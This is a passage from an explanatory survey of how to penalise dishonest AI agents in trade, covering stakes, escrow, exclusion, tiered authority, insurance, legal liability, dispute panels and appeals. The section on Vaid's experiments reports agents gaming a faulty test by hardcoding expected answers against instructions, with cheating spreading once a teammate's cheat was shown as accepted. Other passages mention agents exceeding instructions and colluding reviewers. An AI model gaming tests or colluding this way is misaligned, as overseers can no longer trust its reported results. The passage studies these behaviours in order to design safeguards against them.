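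Staking can backfire if locking up money is expensive. Suppose it costs 7.5% per period and δ is 0.95. Each extra 0.01 of stake then reduces the value of theft by 0.01 per unit of business but reduces the value of honest work by 0.015. For an agent with a lot of business, a larger stake therefore makes theft relatively more attractive.

*Tempting the Agent* shows that, in the slow-changing case, raising the stake never makes an honest agent steal if honest work stays profitable after the cost of the stake. The guarantee would no longer hold if that cost exceeded the fee, a case the paper calls "over-staking" and leaves to future work.

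Larger stakes also reduce the quality of honest work, because they make each unit of business less profitable, so the agent has less reason to invest in attracting more. The paper therefore recommends the smallest stake that prevents deviation. It also suggests paying interest on deposits or accepting assets that have few other uses.

Computer solutions of the full model match the simple formulas when records change slowly. When they change faster, the relationship between reputation and temptation becomes less regular. The model also assumes that every theft leads to forfeiture and that no honest agent loses its stake, so a 10% stake may be too small if B catches only half of A's lies.

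### Other ways to penalise a sender

Stakes are one of several sanctions that B can combine. They differ in who can apply them and how much proof they need.

| Sanction | Who applies it | What the sender loses | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slashing | Whoever holds the deposit | The deposit, and the use of the money until then | Proof that convinces the holder or a panel |
| Escrow | Whoever holds the payment | Payment for one job | Failure of a test both sides agreed to |
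| Reduced authority | One receiver or a marketplace | Larger jobs and access to data | A weak record or a failed audit |
| Exclusion by all receivers | Receivers that share verdicts, or a registry | Nearly all future business | Strong proof, because a mistake is very costly |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer | Premiums, which can rise with each loss | A record of past losses |
| Liability of the principal | A court or tribunal | Damages and legal costs | Proof of the loss, its cause and who is responsible |

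#### Escrow and exclusion

In escrow, a third party holds A's payment until someone has checked the result. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes using a smart contract for this, a program on a blockchain that releases the money once the agent proves it has done the work. Suppose A's gain of 40 from lying is its commission on the order. If the contract pays only after the parts arrive, A earns nothing from a caught lie, which has the same effect as a stake of 40. A would need to deposit only 4 more.

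Escrow is less effective if A profits in some other way, for example because a rival supplier pays it to report that the shelves are empty. A smart contract can also check a mathematical proof by itself, but it needs someone to report whether the parts arrived.

Exclusion by all receivers is much harsher than losing B's business alone, and it harms an honest sender excluded by mistake just as much as a dishonest one.

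*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares exclusion with medieval outlawry, in which a court withdrew the law's protection from a person. In the paper's version, an agent that causes harm loses its registration, and other agents refuse to deal with it because they would risk sanctions themselves. The few companies that train large models could enforce this by refusing to run unregistered agents. That would make exclusion hard to evade but also give those companies great power over which agents may trade.

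#### Reduced authority

Unlike most sanctions, which increase what A loses by lying, restricting A's authority reduces what it can gain. If B limits A's orders to 180 units, a lie gains A at most 18, and the potential damage to its record is enough on its own to deter that lie. A can also keep making claims, so B continues to collect evidence and can raise the limit later.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes formal tiers of authority for agents. Agents start with small, pre-approved tasks. Higher tiers let them accept contracts, find their own trading partners, create subagents and eventually modify themselves, with a larger budget at each step. Audits test whether an agent keeps to its instructions, rejects invented information and responds appropriately to ethical challenges under pressure. The worst of the three results sets the agent's tier.

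An agent's certificate counts for less over time, and an agent that fails a spot check drops to a lower tier immediately. It can regain its tier by passing a new audit. An agent that delegates work is liable for its subagent's violations, and the subagent must itself qualify for the task.

Baxi proves that an agent's exposure never exceeds its tier's budget. This follows almost directly from the budget rule, and "exposure" counts only the penalties written into the agent's contracts. An idle assembly line could cost B far more than those penalties. The audits also measure general robustness, so B would still need its own record of whether A's stock claims turn out to be true.

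*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) links an agent's authority to the size of its deposit. For example, a client needs a security audit of software that controls $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks, but only automated scanners have checked its few security audits. Another has completed 30 security audits that experts reviewed. The second agent can take the job with a standard deposit, while the client either rejects the first or demands a larger deposit. The first agent can build a record through security work where less is at stake.

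This lowers the stake for a proven agent, whereas *Tempting the Agent* gives a reason to raise it as the agent attracts more business. B can account for both by asking for a smaller deposit per unit as A's record improves and a larger total deposit for larger orders. Chishti and colleagues have not tested their design.

#### A capped fund or compulsory insurance

Leibo and colleagues take another idea from Roman law. A slave owner could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to use in business, and the owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. They suggest a "digital peculium", which would require an agent to hold registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might cause.

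A cap makes the risk predictable for A's principal but leaves part of it with B. If the fund holds $500 and a false claim costs B $800, B bears the remaining $300. If ten customers each lost $800 by relying on the same claim, the fund would cover only $500 of their $8,000 in losses. The principal would also have little financial reason to prevent losses above $500.

Insurance can cover larger losses. If 5% of A's claims are false and each false one costs $800, the insurer has to charge at least $40 per order. If 25% are false, it has to charge at least $200, which is all B gains from a successful order. A poor record therefore raises the premium even if nobody can prove that A lied. This works only if the insurer sees the record and adjusts the premium to match. With a flat premium, A would have less reason to be careful, because the insurer would pay for its mistakes.

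#### Liability of the principal

Legal liability can make A's principal pay more than it has deposited. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that current protocols show whether an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They call this the "legal attribution gap".

It is fairly easy to hold a company responsible for what its own chatbot tells customers. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Disputes between agents of different firms are less straightforward. Leibo and colleagues expect owners to argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw their agent's decision. Blycha and colleagues think this defence should fail, because the legal test is whether the *kind* of harm was foreseeable, and published incidents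 already show agents exceeding their instructions.

Courts could go further and impose strict liability, which makes the principal pay without proof of fault. B would then not have to show whether A lied or made an honest error. Blycha and colleagues warn that principals might stop using agents if they could not trace, manage and insure this risk, and propose a registry that links each agent to an identified legal person.

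When a claim passes through several agents, Tomašev and colleagues would have liability follow the contracts. If A relied on a false report from C and B suffered a loss as a result, B would claim the loss from A, and A would try to recover the money from C. Long chains could make it impossible to find anyone responsible, so at agreed points an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask its human principal for new authority.

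### Whether a penalty deters the AI or only its principal

Xu argues that nobody can shame an agent, imprison it or fine it in any meaningful way. Leibo and colleagues note that an AI system without property has nothing to lose, and cite an argument that giving it property would make it deterrable. That would work only if the system acted to protect what it owned. A model that nobody had trained or instructed to preserve its money might keep paying fines until its account was empty, without changing its behaviour.

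For A, a lost stake works like lost business, because the cost falls on its principal, who can then replace or retrain the model. This doesn't work if the principal has died or hidden its identity. Leibo and colleagues compare such an agent to a ship, which a court can seize and sell when it can't reach the owner. A court could similarly take an agent's funds to compensate the victim, or cancel its registration to stop it, whether or not the threat had influenced the agent beforehand.

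A penalty might also influence other AI systems that read about it. Evidence on this comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. They could submit honest code, report the faulty test, or cheat, against their instructions, by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer.

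Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code. The table gives results from separate experiments with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

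Catching cheats was not enough to stop them from spreading. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated.

Vaid gives two explanations. The first is that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, and they often cited the label in their written reasoning. The second is that the record shows agents a method that works, even if it was rejected. This matters for shared credibility records, because if B publishes exactly how A deceived it, other agents could learn the trick while reading about the penalty. B could publish the verdict without the method. Vaid has not yet tested whether removing rejected cheats from the record helps.

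The experiments do not show that threats of punishment are useless. The note described a teammate's penalty without giving its size or saying that the reader would face one too. It also combined the penalty with the reversal, so it is unclear which reduced cheating. In addition, the agents had no honest way to pass the faulty test, whereas A can usually tell the truth about stock and still earn a fee.

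Warnings worked well if they came before the record showed that a cheat had been accepted. When the record did not show whether a cheat had been accepted or rejected, a chat message from an honest agent reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. Once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

The effect also carried over to new problems within one conversation. Of the agents that had seen cheating accepted, 70% cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. Restarting an agent may therefore do more to prevent repeated cheating than penalising the agent does.

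Models differed greatly. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat accepted, it reported the faulty test. A's principal could probably improve honesty more by switching models than by showing the current one a list of penalties.

### Who judges, and how a sender can appeal

A penalty needs someone with the power to impose it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. A company that runs all the agents can switch one off. Companies that share a platform can agree on rules, but none of them controls the others' agents. The open internet has no central authority, and rules have to emerge from many separate bodies.

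Tomašev and colleagues describe a procedure that could work between companies. A deposits its stake before the job starts, and the system treats the job as successful unless B objects within a set period. To object, B must put up a bond of the same size. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides whether A loses its stake.

The matching bond discourages false complaints. Suppose the stake is 53, the winner takes the loser's deposit, and the panel wrongly upholds 5% of false complaints. B would lose about 48 on average by making one. But the bond would also keep B silent about a real lie if B thought its chance of winning was below one half. Each unreported lie lowers q, so A needs a larger stake. The period for objections must also last until the parts are due, which keeps A's money locked up for longer.

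The models on a panel can also all make the same mistake, such as misreading the supplier's page, and slash the stake of the one agent that was right. Tomašev and colleagues consider paying panel members for agreeing with the majority as one way to verify results, but this would give the members even less reason to side with that agent.

An appeal can reduce this danger. Suppose a second panel overturns 60% of wrongful penalties but also 10% of correct ones. The rate of wrongful penalties falls from 5% to 2%, and the share of lies that are penalized falls from 50% to 45%. The stake has to rise from 53 to 57, but an honest sender's average forfeit falls from 2.6 to 1.1 per period. The second panel needs different evidence or different kinds of judges, because otherwise it may repeat the first panel's error.

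Some penalties take effect before an agent can appeal. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a sudden drop in an agent's reputation should automatically cancel its permissions throughout the delegation chain. This would contain a compromised agent, but a burst of false complaints could also trigger it. A temporary suspension is the safer automatic response because a panel can lift it later, and slashing can wait until the panel has decided.

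#### Restoring a sender after it makes amends

Suppose A discovers its error, tells B before the order ships and pays for the delay. If A gets no credit for this, it may stay silent instead, since B might never find out. Tomašev and colleagues propose retroactive corrections, which give A a reason to repair mistakes even after the deadline for objections, when its stake is no longer at risk. Chishti and colleagues would let a penalised agent rebuild its record by passing strict checks on later work.

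However, easy forgiveness also weakens the deterrent against lying. *Tempting the Agent* finds that an agent has more reason to deviate if more of its record would survive the deviation. In A's case, if amends let it earn 8 per period instead of 6 after a caught lie, the stake needed to deter the lie rises from 44 to 62, even before accounting for wrongful penalties. B could restore A's standing fully after an honest error that A reported, but only gradually after a lie that B uncovered.

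#### Collusion among enforcers

Judges may also collude with the parties. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a customer could falsely report failures to damage a competitor, and that agents could act together to blacklist a rival. Chishti and colleagues describe reviewers who approve bad work by agents they favour. They propose assigning reviewers at random and having others check important decisions independently.

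Random assignment helps if most reviewers are honest. Suppose 20% are corrupt. If A could choose its own reviewer, it could always pick a corrupt one. A random panel of three has a corrupt majority about 10% of the time, and a panel of seven about 3%. Larger panels require more reviews, and they offer no protection if one party fills most of the pool with Sybil identities.

Leibo and colleagues also consider penalties for those around the offender. Its supervisor could lose some authority, and its peers could go on probation if they had failed to monitor it. This gives them a reason to watch each other and turn away agents with bad records. But it could also encourage them to hide a violation, since reporting it might get them penalized. A group that promptly reports its own member's lie should therefore face a smaller penalty than one that conceals it.
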